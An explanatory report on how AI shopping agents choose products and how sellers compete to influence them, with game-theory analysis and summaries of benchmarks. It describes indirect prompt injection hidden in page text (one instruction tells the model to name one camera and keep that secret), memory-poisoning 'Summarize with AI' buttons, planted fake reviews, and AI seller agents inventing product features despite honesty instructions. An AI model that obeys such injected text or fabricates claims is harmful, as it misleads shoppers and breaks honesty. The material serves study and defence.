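# Collective dynamics when many AI agents buy and recommend on behalf of users

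## How AI agents come to choose what people buy

An AI shopping agent is a program that uses a large language model to look for products on a person's behalf. Some only suggest a few products, with links. Others also fill the cart, enter the address and pay. Both kinds are buying agents, meaning AI systems that choose a product for a user.

Much of what a buying agent reads is seller content, meaning listings, web pages, reviews and articles that a seller controls or pays for. Sellers have begun to rewrite this content so that AI systems choose or cite it more often. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), or optimisation for short. It can be honest, as when a seller adds a missing battery life to a listing. It becomes manipulation when it influences the agent's choice through anything other than true information about the product. The effects on a market depend on how many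 sellers optimise at once and how many shoppers rely on the same agent.

### From request to purchase

Suppose someone types "find me a wristband under $100" into a chat assistant. The request sets a budget but doesn't say whether the wristband should count steps, run for a week on one charge or survive a swim. The model fills these gaps using its training and the standing instructions written by its developer or the company running the service. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a simulated shop called ACES to study how agents choose (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). In their standing instruction, they told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and that it should pick what would suit "a typical person".

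The agent next turns the request into queries and sends them to a web search engine or a shop's own search box. The platform, meaning the company that runs the search or the marketplace, controls which products come back and in what order. It can also add products from outside merchants. Amazon's Shop Direct programme, for example, brings in more than 100 million products from over 400,000 such merchants, according to Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*.

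Only a handful of those products reach the model. A language model works from its context window, the limited amount of text and images it can process at one time. The agent's software copies some of the search results into that window, next to the user's one-line request about a wristband. In ACES, the model received eight listings, either as a screenshot of a grid or as a ranked text list. Sellers write the titles and descriptions and set the prices, customers leave ratings, and the platform decides the order and adds labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".

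The model then compares the products. Developers have the most control over this step, through training, although no engineer sets by hand how much a dollar of price should count against a day of battery life. Recent models handle a stated budget well. The newest ones tested in ACES, which date from 2025 and have since had successors, almost never broke a price limit. Models have more trouble when facts are missing. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of an agent that had to find *Star Wars* clothing for under $50 when neither of two listings gave a price. The agent picked the Walmart listing over the eBay one, partly because of "typical Walmart pricing". An agent could likewise choose a wristband with no visible price for our shopper partly because of the shop's name.

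Models also differ in what they pick. From the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time.

Services differ in what they do after comparing products. Guo and colleagues distinguish *assistance*, in which the AI draws up a shortlist and the user picks from it, from *delegation*, in which the agent selects one product and the user only approves the purchase. Amazon's chatbot Rufus and ChatGPT's shopping research are examples of assistance. Muse, a personal agent that Meta introduced in September 2026, can research products and then buy them. Users can reject the AI's choices in both modes, and shoppers turn down about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to research that Broderick reported in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could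 cost brands* (2026).

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) describes two ways an agent can pay if the user approves. (Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops; BFCM stands for Black Friday and Cyber Monday.) ChatGPT and Google mostly use a commerce protocol, a standard through which stores that support it hand their checkout directly to the agent. Muse and xAI's Grok use the store's ordinary web pages, clicking and filling in forms as a person would. The second method's share of agents' orders on Forter's network rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November, and Muse arrived between those weeks.

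### How far this had gone by late 2026

Published figures on AI shopping range from 0.05 per cent of payments to 20 per cent of all spending, mostly because they measure different things. Forter distinguishes three of them. *AI-referred traffic* is people who click through to a shop from an assistant. *AI-influenced sales* are purchases in which AI played any part. An *agentic order* is one that the agent itself placed. Most of the numbers below come from vendors, which sell software or services to retailers and stand to gain if retailers take AI shopping seriously.

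The use of AI to recommend products has grown quickly. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI-referred visits to US retail sites on Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026, were up 91% on a year earlier and nearly fifteen times their 2024 level. Adobe, which sells analytics software, also found that these visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, compared with 17% the year before. Someone who asks an assistant to compare wristbands has probably already decided to buy one, so the gap need not mean that AI persuades people to buy. The growth is also from a small base, as AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic in an analysis by the consulting firm Bain, cited in Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026).

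The largest figures measure AI's influence on purchases. Salesforce, another vendor, forecast that AI would drive about 21% of worldwide spending over Cyber Week, the days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, or $75.8 billion of $357 billion. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports both this forecast and a finding that autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions over the same period, so the Salesforce total must count sales that AI influenced at some point.

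Purchases completed by AI agents are still rare. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025, which would put the agents' share at roughly 0.05%. *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on American Black Friday spending from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives higher estimates of 0.4% of online transactions by number and 0.2% by value. These two shares fit poorly with Forter's finding that the average agentic order was worth $218, against $98 for a direct purchase, since larger orders should make the share by value higher than the share by number. The figures may cover different sets of transactions, so the safest conclusion is only that the true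 share is well below 1%.

High growth rates mean little here because agent shopping started from such a low base. Forter counted 197 times as many agentic orders during Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a vendor that verifies shopping agents, saw agent traffic rise a hundredfold in 45 days.

Surveys show the same gap between asking AI for help and letting it buy. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) reports that 69% of US consumers told the marketing company Impact in September that they planned to use AI in their holiday shopping, mostly to find deals, compare prices and summarise promotions. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Consumers have some reason to be cautious.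 When Visa, which has a business interest in agent payments, sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion.

For now, agents affect markets mainly through what they recommend. A seller dropped from an agent's shortlist loses the sale whether a person or an agent makes the purchase.

### Why the whole market needs separate study

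The steps above explain why testing one agent with one shopper can show whether the agent respects a budget, but not what happens to prices, sales or quality once such agents are common.

When a model picks one of eight wristbands listed in its context window, any sale one seller gains is lost by another. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description once, and that product's share of the agent's choices rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. The other seven products together lost the same amount. Their sellers would presumably respond, but the test changed only one description, so it doesn't measure the effect of their response.

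Many users also share a few models. Muse (53%), Grok (19%) and ChatGPT (18%) together placed 90% of agentic orders on Forter's network in the week to 29 November. A shared model's odd habit repeats in every purchase it handles, instead of averaging out as one person's would among a thousand human shoppers. A change to the model also reaches all its users at once. ACES showed that market share shifted substantially between products when Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, though no seller had changed anything.

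Sellers learn what those models tend to choose, and Guo and colleagues note that retailers already alter their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations. In the simulated markets of *Toolflation* (2026), AI sellers repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of software tools, and AI buyers chose among the tools. In most of the markets the buyers did about as well as before, and sometimes better, because the new descriptions contained useful detail. In the four worst markets, unsupported claims spread and the buyers' success rate fell sharply, in some of them from 88–89% to 29–31%.

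### Some terms from game theory and welfare economics

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two invented sellers, A and B, illustrate the terms that matter for these markets. They sell similar wristbands through the same buying agent and share $100,000 of profit. Each can keep a plain, accurate listing or spend $15,000 to manipulate the agent. If both do the same thing, they split the profit equally. If only one manipulates the agent, that seller takes 80%. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's, in thousands of dollars, after the cost of manipulation.

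| | B keeps a plain listing | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a plain listing** | 50, 50 | 20, 65 |
| **A manipulates** | 65, 20 | 35, 35 |

A *best response* is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If B keeps a plain listing, A's best response is to manipulate, because that earns A 65 instead of 50.

A *dominant strategy* is the best choice whatever the other player does. If B manipulates, A earns 35 by manipulating and 20 by abstaining, so manipulating is best for A in this case too. Manipulating is therefore A's dominant strategy and, since the table is symmetrical, also B's.

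A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each choice is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own. The only one in this game is the bottom right cell. A game can also have an equilibrium without dominant strategies. Suppose two sellers, A and B, must each write a listing for either runners or swimmers. Each earns 60 if they choose different groups and 40 if they choose the same one. Neither choice is always best, but there are two equilibria, one where A chooses runners and B chooses swimmers, and one where they do the reverse.

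The wristband table is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, manipulating) whatever the others do, yet all do worse when all defect than when none do. Both sellers end up with 35 when they could have had 50. Manipulation raises a seller's sales profit by 30 whatever the rival does, from 50 to 80 or from 20 to 50, so any manipulation cost between 0 and 30 produces the dilemma. Above 30, both sellers would rather keep plain listings. At zero, both still manipulate but finish with 50 each, the same as if neither had.

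The table doesn't show the effect on the shopper, which can be measured by *consumer surplus*, or what the chosen product is worth to the buyer minus the price paid. If a wristband is worth $120 to our user and costs $90, the surplus is $30. If manipulation steers the agent to another $90 wristband worth only $95 to them, the surplus drops to $5, even though the purchase stays within the budget.

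Such a loss may not show up in sales figures. Suppose A's wristband is better for half of users and B's is better for the other half, with the same values and prices as before. With plain listings, the agent matches each user to the right wristband, and everyone gets $30 of surplus. If both sellers manipulate and the agent's choice becomes a coin toss, each seller still makes half of the sales, but half of the users get the wrong wristband, and the average surplus falls to $17.50.

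## How a seller's text can move an agent's choice

Buying agents rely on seller content, so a seller can change an agent's choice without changing the product or its price, even when every competing listing stays the same. The methods range from honest to plainly deceptive, and six of them cover most of what researchers and journalists have found.

### Six ways to influence an agent

A seller can honestly influence an agent's choice by supplying the facts the agent needs. An agent looking for a swimming wristband can use a depth rating, but not a phrase like "built for an active life". Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and found that relevance to the request and a high position in the context window most reliably got a page cited. Prices, recent dates and other easily extracted facts also help, but less consistently. Wan and colleagues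 (2024), whose work Martinez summarises, tested models on conflicting sources. The models favoured pages that addressed the question directly, often over pages with signs of credibility such as scientific references. A clear listing can therefore help dishonest sellers as well as honest ones.

Firms that sell optimisation often promise gains of "up to 40%". Martinez traces the figure to the 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced the term GEO. Adding quotations to a page raised its share of the generated answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. But the researchers gave the model five pages directly, so the test skipped the search step. Kim and colleagues (2026) included that step in a test called SAGEO Arena. There, rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results and cut its final citations by 6%. Like the 2024 paper,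 most of the experiments below give the model the seller's text directly.

A second method is to add a persuasive sentence, of the kind found on packaging, without changing the specifications. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such a sentence is worth in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, to find the point at which the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the sentence's *price-equivalent*. Each product carried the sentence equally often and appeared first equally often, so a preference for one product or for the first position can't explain the results. The table gives price-equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price.

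| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0 |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0 |

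For GPT-4o, the line about 10,000 customers offset a price difference of about $17 on $130 headphones. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the scarcity line 95% of the time, but this advantage disappeared once the product cost about 2% more. Claude Sonnet mostly avoided that product. The text's meaning mattered as well as its tone, since the recommendation from audio experts offset a price difference of only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

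Such sentences probably work because, if true, they carry some information, and because the model has little else to distinguish two otherwise identical products. Other tests also found uneven effects. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, tried eight common promotional devices on four models, and only product ratings worked consistently. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 agents and found the agents far more sensitive than people to order, ratings, price and nudges. The table's exact figures warrant some caution because Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of headphones and mostly older AI models.

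The third method is to exaggerate. A seller can claim that a wristband is waterproof when it isn't, leave out the warning against swimming, or surround the warning with awards and praise. An agent can't test the wristband and often has only the seller's page to rely on. AI systems that write for sellers also exaggerate without being asked. *Toolflation* cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which AI merchants told to beat a rival claimed features their product lacked, even when they were also told to be honest.

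Sellers can also plant articles on other sites, disguised as reviews, rankings or buyer's guides. Agreement between independent sources is normally good evidence, but a model that compares several pages may not detect that one seller paid for all of them. The method works best when there are few other sources to contradict the articles. Qing Xiao, who studies AI at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point about niche topics in The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026).

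The fifth method is a hidden instruction, which is text on a page written for the model instead of the shopper, telling it to favour a product. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. It can work because the user's request, the developer's instructions and the seller's page all reach the model as text in the same context window. Developers train models to treat these differently, but nothing in the text guarantees that they will. Martinez describes a 2024 experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues in which injected text raised a page by about three ranks in a commercial Perplexity model. Nestaas and colleagues later manipulated several live search assistants.

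The last method targets the assistant's memory, where many services keep facts and preferences between conversations. If a seller gets a line about its brand into that memory, the assistant may treat it as the user's own preference. The entry can then affect every later request on the subject until the user deletes it, whereas a manipulated web page can affect only the requests for which the agent retrieves it.

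### How well models resist

*SafeGEO*, by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), is one of the most thorough tests of a single seller's influence. They wrote 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors, office chairs and headphones, and used ChatGPT's shopping research to collect real candidate products and sources. For each request, they picked three products that suited the user less well than the best option, often because the product failed a stated requirement. They then rewrote one seller page for one of these products and changed nothing else. The rewrites used the methods above, except memory entries, both individually and in combination.

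Wen and colleagues also prepared a truthful version of each page, with the same layout and the product's main limitation left in, to check that the new format alone made no difference. The next table compares this version with the average of eight realistic manipulations, such as a seller's page made to look like an independent buyer's guide.

| Model | Flawed product in top three: truthful page | Flawed product in top three: manipulated page | First choice breaks a requirement: truthful page | First choice breaks a requirement: manipulated page |
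|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

The truthful rewrite hardly helped the flawed products, since clear facts about an unsuitable product give an agent no reason to choose it. The manipulated page moved them from the bottom of the list to the top. But good products often remained on the shortlist. With Gemma, the top three included a best-fitting product 67.9% of the time, against 71.2% with the truthful page. A user who compares all three suggestions could still find it, but an agent that buys its own first choice would usually buy something that breaks a requirement.

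Wen and colleagues also compared Gemma's answers on the truthful and manipulated pages to see how the manipulation worked. When the evidence behind an answer had shifted towards the misleading text, the model missed the product's flaw 54.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% when it hadn't shifted. The product reached the top three in 92.8% of cases where the model missed the flaw and 58.6% of cases where the model recognised it, so recognising the flaw was often not enough to keep the product out.

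This may explain why some defences worked better than others. The most effective one made the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking anything. It reduced how often the flawed product appeared in the top three to 39.1% for Qwen, 49.9% for Gemma and 73.2% for Devstral, all still far above the rates for truthful pages. Telling the models to ignore commands in the sources had almost no effect, presumably because most manipulations contained no commands.

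None of these four models is among the strongest on the market. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a more recent test in which nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The 37% is an average across models that differed widely. Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, and if every model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time. This suggests that some models can reject a crude fraud every time, but the test doesn't measure how they handle a plausible one.

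Claude models have done worse against more persistent manipulation. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that repeatedly edited one web source and checked how the model's ranking changed, while the other sources and their order stayed fixed. Two Claude models in commercial use ranked the attacker's chosen option first in 62 of 124 trials. The trials covered only eight combinations of request and model, so the 50% success rate is a rough guide. Still, a seller who can test a page against an agent and revise it has a much better chance than one who posts an obvious fake.

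Deployed assistants also pass on bad sources that no researcher has planted. Podqi, a company, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about 151 brands and found risky shops in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). These shops impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned the user against it. The count doesn't show how many of the sites had optimised their text for AI.

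### Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins

People agree that stating a depth rating is honest and inventing a review is not, but they disagree about the cases in between, partly because they apply different tests. Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness as the test. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, hold that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, since both use the same techniques. Xie Yongjiang, a law and internet governance scholar at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, stresses disclosure. According to The Star, Xie told *China Youth Daily* that GEO can amount to "stealth advertising" because it presents paid content as neutral advice with no advertising label.

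Martinez proposes four tests, all of which a page must pass. The rewrite must keep the facts and their qualifications. Statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The page must inform the user and contain no hidden commands for the model. The seller must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. These tests catch problems that a check for truth alone would miss. For example, a wristband page that drops the warning against swimming fails the first test even if every sentence on it is true.

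Framing is harder to classify. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" express the same fact, and a seller who used the first sentence on an openly commercial page could pass all four of Martinez's tests. But the wording was worth 22% of the price with GPT-4o and had no effect with Llama 3.3 70B. If manipulation means moving the agent's choice by anything other than true information, the first sentence manipulates GPT-4o, because both versions contain the same information. Whether a true sentence manipulates can therefore depend on which model reads it, and the seller may not know.

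The uncertainty also makes enforcement harder. The rewritten pages that Li and colleagues study keep their facts, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. They gain an advantage through statistics, citations and an authoritative style, which good pages have too. Li and colleagues therefore trained the step that ranks sources to prefer an original page to its rewritten version, and gave the answering model guidance on which sources to rely on. Across seven rewriting methods and five models, this reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the models kept 94.12% of their use of ordinary sources. But the training penalises the rewriting itself, so a seller who used the same method just to make a true page clearer would presumably be ranked lower too.

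### What sellers already do, and what it costs

Real companies use even the last of the six methods. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to add instructions to AI assistants' memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. The button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of checking links in email traffic, the researchers found over 50 distinct prompts like this from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services.

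All of these companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. They needed little skill, because free tools and website plugins generate the buttons. Microsoft, which sells both an AI assistant and security software, counted attempts, not successes. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

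On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer rights programme to show how planted articles work. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes the steps. An industry insider bought a program called Liqing GEO on an e-commerce site and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than a dozen promotional articles, with made-up user feedback and a forged rating that put the wristband first in its industry, then published two of them through accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, an AI model repeated the false claims when asked about the Apollo-9 by name.

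That first result is not very surprising, because the only available pages about the Apollo-9 were fake. Over the next three days, the insider published 11 more articles, including expert reviews, rankings and testimonials. The insider then asked several models to recommend a smart health bracelet, without naming one, and two of them listed the Apollo-9. Getting a product recommended without naming it is much harder. In Sharma's (2026) study of 112 start-ups, which Martinez describes, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products by name but mentioned them in only 3.32% of general requests.

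The demonstration doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed, but the cause of this success is clear, because no honest source could have recommended a wristband that didn't exist. The Star reports that some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, but that within a few days most chatbots indicated the wristband wasn't real. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said the same of the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's answer doesn't address whether Qwen could find and repeat a false article, which wouldn't require any change to the model's reasoning.

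These services are cheap. The news site Sixth Tone found three-month subscriptions on Chinese shopping platforms for between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to the China Media Project. A seller who makes 60 yuan of profit on each wristband would recover the lower price with 60 extra sales in three months, and the higher one with about 550. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could place them among the top three on any AI platform. Nobody has shown that providers can do this, and they have an obvious interest in saying they can.

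Listed companies pay more to shape what chatbots tell investors about their earnings. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports fees of roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter. The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the company's preferred version. The Star cites an estimate by the research firm iiMedia that China's GEO industry, including honest work, grew 67% in 2025 to almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion).

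A vendor can sell the same service to competing firms, though they can't all rank in the top three. The founder of one GEO company told CCTV that every business loves the service, and that "they all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning" while doing it themselves.

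## What happens when several sellers manipulate the same agent

When only one seller manipulates an agent, that seller can take sales from every competitor. Once the competitors do the same, the advantage may shrink, disappear or turn into a loss for all the sellers. The situation can be a prisoner's dilemma only if every seller ends up worse off than if none had manipulated the agent.

With two sellers, a table of four cells is enough to check for one. With more, it is easier to count the manipulators. Let H(k) be the profit of an honest seller when k others manipulate, and M(k) the profit of a manipulating seller when k sellers do so, itself included. In a market of n sellers, a dilemma requires that:

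- joining always pays, so M(k + 1) is greater than H(k) however many others already manipulate;
- everyone loses when everyone joins, so M(n) is less than H(0).

The two wristband sellers in the earlier table meet both conditions. The experiments below measure recommendations, rankings or shares of an answer instead of profit, and their conclusions depend heavily on which measure they use.

### The experiment behind the claim

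Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) first argued that AI search puts sellers in a prisoner's dilemma, in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They put 50 test pages for invented cameras, books and news stories on their own website and asked live AI search services to choose among them. Some pages had instructions hidden in tiny white text. One instruction called the PixelBlitz Lightweight Pro the best camera to buy and told the model to mention no other camera and keep the message secret.

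The first experiment had a single manipulator. Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search service, chose among invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without a hidden instruction and 59.4% of the time with one, slightly more often than the real cameras (57.9%). The percentages needn't add up to 100 because one answer could recommend several cameras.

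In another test, Bing compared two invented cameras, A and B. It always recommended both when neither camera's page was written to manipulate it. When A's page was, Bing recommended A 2.5 times as often as B. Bing already recommended A every time, so the manipulation worked by making it recommend B less often.

Nestaas and colleagues tested the dilemma itself with four competing listings, raising the number of manipulators from zero to four. They ran the test on Bing and on three models available to users of Perplexity, another AI search service. When all four pages contained hidden instructions, the models recommended the products less often than when none did. If recommendations stand in for profit, the dilemma's second condition holds. The drop is likely because each instruction was to mention only one product, and a model could not follow all four at once. Claude 3 Opus often refused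 to recommend anything when several pages contained such instructions.

The first condition is less secure. The charts in the 2025 conference version print a number at each step, without saying what it is. The numbers fit the change in a seller's own chance of a recommendation when it joins the manipulators, in percentage points:

| Service or model | First seller to join | Second | Third | Fourth |
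|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0 | +32 | +28 | −16 |
| Perplexity's default model | 0 | +26 | +41 | −5 |
| Mistral Large | +18 | +29 | +28 | −32 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −5 | +17 | −7 | −99 |

If that reading is right, the fourth seller does worse on every system by joining the manipulation. On Claude it loses almost all its recommendations, because Claude nearly always recommended the one honest book among three manipulated ones. Sellers who cared only about how often their own book was recommended would stop at three manipulators on most of these systems. On Claude they would stop at two or never start, although gaps of five or seven points may be noise.

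Nestaas and colleagues still conclude that every seller has a reason to manipulate the agent, whatever the others do, because manipulation raises a product's recommendation rate *relative to its competitors*. That is a sensible measure if each shopper buys only one product. Suppose shoppers choose at random among the cameras Bing recommends. When both sellers' pages are honest, Bing always recommends both A and B, and each makes half the sales. If A manipulates and Bing still recommends A every time but B only 40% of the time, A makes all the sales in 60% of cases and half of them in the rest. Its share of sales rises from 50% to 80%, although Bing recommends it no more often than before.

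But the relative measure weakens the other half of the claim, that sellers lose when they all manipulate. If both camera sellers manipulate and Bing recommends each camera less often, each seller can still make half the sales. They lose together only if some shoppers get no recommendation and then buy nothing, or buy from someone else. The argument for a dilemma therefore relies on relative standing to show that sellers will manipulate, and on absolute recommendation rates to show that they lose by it. Both can be true of the same market, but the search tests don't establish that they are.

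A second set of tests used plugins, the add-on tools that chatbots could call at the time. Some news plugins drew on a single source, such as the BBC or CNN, and a neutral one collected news from many. Calling a plugin the best news source on the internet had little effect, so the manipulators accused the organisations behind rival plugins of involvement in scandals such as human trafficking. When only one plugin used this tactic, the models chose it up to 7.2 times as often as the other news plugins.

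When several plugins manipulated, the result depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus picked one plugin per request and chose the neutral one by default. One manipulator could override that choice, but when several manipulated, Claude went back to the neutral plugin, which was honest, or picked none. GPT-4 Turbo could pick several plugins and mostly ignored the neutral one. A plugin always gained by manipulating GPT-4 Turbo, but the single-source plugins lost selections overall when several did it. This is the closest the experiments come to a dilemma that meets both conditions.

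Outsiders can lose too. When three invented cameras manipulated Bing instead of one, it recommended all the cameras less often, including the real brands.

The setting was artificial because the test pages appeared only when the request named the researchers' website. To check whether this mattered, the researchers hid an instruction on their laboratory's GitHub page and asked about the laboratory without mentioning that page. Bing and every model they tried through Perplexity repeated the planted claim that GitHub was the best source. But this check involved only one manipulator.

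The models' age is a bigger problem. Microsoft changed Bing after the researchers reported the attacks, and Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo are several generations old. Caville and colleagues attacked newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, but with one attacker at a time. Nobody seems to have published the four-listing test on current models. When Buecheler and colleagues described the dynamic as "prisoner's-dilemma-like" in October 2026, they still cited the original experiment. Current models may obey hidden instructions less often, which would reduce what a seller gains by joining in, or refuse more often, which would leave sellers worse off when they all join in. We can't tell from the old results which effect is larger.

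### When honest rewriting spreads

Most sellers who optimise their pages use milder methods than hiding instructions in white text. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these, such as polishing the prose, adding statistics or putting a summary at the top of the page. Its dataset contains over 1,900 requests and about 16,000 documents. In the shopping tests, GPT-4o mini received up to ten product descriptions from Amazon, the games shop Steam or Google Books, and recommended the best five in order.

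The *adoption rate*, written α, is the share of competing sellers who use a given method to rewrite their product pages. Each such seller's gain is the product's rank when nobody rewrites minus its rank when a share α of sellers do. Δ(α) is the average of these gains, taken first over the sellers who rewrite and then over all requests. Suppose two of ten wristband sellers rewrite their pages, so α is 0.2. One climbs from fourth place to second, a gain of 2, and the other slips from sixth to seventh, a gain of −1. Their average gain for this request is 0.5.

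With only one seller rewriting, most methods had almost no effect. Of 54 combinations of method and subject, only three produced a statistically significant gain, all of them in shopping. The best method was to put a summary written for the model at the top of the page, which raised Amazon products by an average of 0.36 places. Even this left 61.0% of the products where they were and moved 12.8% of them down. No method worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where adding statistics lowered Amazon products by 0.82 places.

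The order in which the model received the products mattered far more than rewriting their text. Moving an Amazon product to first place in the context window raised it by 2.77 places in GPT-4o mini's answer, nearly eight times the effect of the best rewrite. Conventional search optimisation, which aims for a higher place in the results the model reads, may therefore help a seller more than text written to influence the model.

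The researchers then increased the number of sellers using the two best methods from one in ten to all ten, and the average gain fell steadily towards zero. They call this a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one seller gains, others lose.

When every seller rewrites its listing, the average gain in rank must be zero, because the places of the ten products add up to 55 both before and after. (The model's output includes only five products, so this is exact only if the benchmark also ranks the other five.) The average would be zero whether the rewrites made every listing more useful or filled every listing with lies. A ranking can therefore show which sellers gain at others' expense, but not whether the group as a whole is better or worse off.

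Sellers may also still want to rewrite when the gain shrinks. Δ(α) compares a seller's rank with its rank in a market where nobody rewrites, but a seller deciding whether to join needs to compare rewriting with holding out while the others rewrite. Suppose nine of ten sellers rewrite and gain an average of 0.05 places each. Gains and losses must balance, so the tenth seller drops 0.45 places. It now has a stronger reason to rewrite than when fewer sellers did, even though the other nine have gained almost nothing.

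### Standing still while rivals rewrite

Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in *Beyond the Vacuum* (August 2026). They took 1,000 test questions, each with five web pages, and picked one page as the target. They then had an AI system rewrite none, one, two, three or all four of the rival pages, which gave adoption rates of 0 to 80%. The system rewrote some rivals with a random mixture of 15 methods, some by adding quotations, and some with AutoGEO, a set of rules that researchers had derived by studying which changes raise citations.

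The researchers scored a page by its share of the answer's text, with earlier sentences counting for more. With five pages, the average share is about 20%. The table shows the target's share when OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers. The last column shows an AI judge's score for how faithful the results were to the original source when no rivals rewrote their pages.

| What the target page did | Share, no rivals rewriting | Share, average over all adoption rates | Faithfulness |
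|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.03 | 17.99 | 8.29 |
| Added quotations | 21.96 | 19.60 | 5.08 |
| Became more concise | 23.44 | 21.10 | 7.99 |
| Used AutoGEO | 27.16 | 24.75 | 6.58 |
| Used the researchers' own method | 32.62 | 29.93 | 4.90 |

The first row shows that a page left unchanged loses share when its rivals rewrite theirs. The average of 17.99 includes the cases with no rewriting, so the share in the remaining cases must be about 17.5. When Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, the share fell less, from 20.18 to 19.16.

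Comparing the other rows with the first shows how much a seller gains by rewriting. AutoGEO adds about 7.1 points when no rivals rewrite and 6.8 on average across the adoption rates. The corresponding gains for concise rewriting are 3.4 and 3.1 points, while the gain from adding statistics rises slightly, from 3.1 to 3.7. A seller's incentive to rewrite therefore hardly weakens as rivals do the same, although everyone's level falls. This is better evidence for the first condition of the dilemma than anything in C-SEO Bench, at least for methods that work and before subtracting any costs.

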